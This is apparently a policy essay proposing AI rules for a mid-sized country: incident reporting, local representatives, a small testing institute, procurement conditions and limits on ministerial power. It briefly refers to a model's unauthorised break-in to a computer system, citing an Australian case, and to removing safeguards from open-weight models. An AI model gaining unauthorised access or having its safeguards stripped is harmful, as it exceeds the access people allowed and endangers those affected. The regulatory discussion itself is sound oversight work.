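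The country needs its own rule on incidents. A covered developer could have 72 hours to report any unauthorised access by its models to a computer system in the country, even if nobody was hurt. Officials would then hear directly from the developer about a break-in like Australia's, though only after the developer had noticed it. Somebody must be available to read reports at weekends, so the work might occupy three of the fifteen staff. A developer that sells nothing in the country could still ignore the rule.

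Larger foreign companies would also appoint a domestic representative, giving officials someone to contact and hold responsible. South Korea sets its threshold at a million daily users, about 2 per cent of its population. The same share here would be roughly 400,000 people. The requirement could apply once a company reached either that many daily users or $20 million in local revenue. Smaller developers could enter the market without this expense, but they would be harder to reach in an emergency.

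The other twelve staff would test models. If a thorough test takes four people six weeks, three groups could complete about 24 tests in a 48-week year. That is too few, because several dozen models have probably already been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Five institutes of this size could complete 120 tests if they divided the work and accepted each other's results, but the country would then depend on its partners' competence and on their continued access to models. Its own team should do the tests that nobody else will, such as checking whether a model refuses dangerous requests in the national language as reliably as in English.

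When buying AI systems, the government could require test results from a partner institute and a tested plan for switching suppliers. The plan would protect hospitals if another government suddenly cut off a model. These requirements would also raise prices and rule out some good products from companies too small to supply the evidence.

Local start-ups that adapt a foreign model should be responsible only for the risks their own changes create, and the ministry could offer them free advice. This exemption must not cover a firm that removes the safeguards from an open-weight model, because removing them takes very little compute and can make the model much more dangerous. Some harmless firms would then have to show that their changes hadn't weakened the safeguards.

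Finally, parliament should put the duties, the maximum penalties and the right of appeal in the statute, and let ministers set the compute threshold, the forms and the list of accepted foreign documents. Ministers could then respond within weeks if the EU changed its threshold or Congress overrode California's law. But a minister trying to attract a foreign data centre could also raise the threshold until no developer was covered, so any increase should need a vote in parliament.
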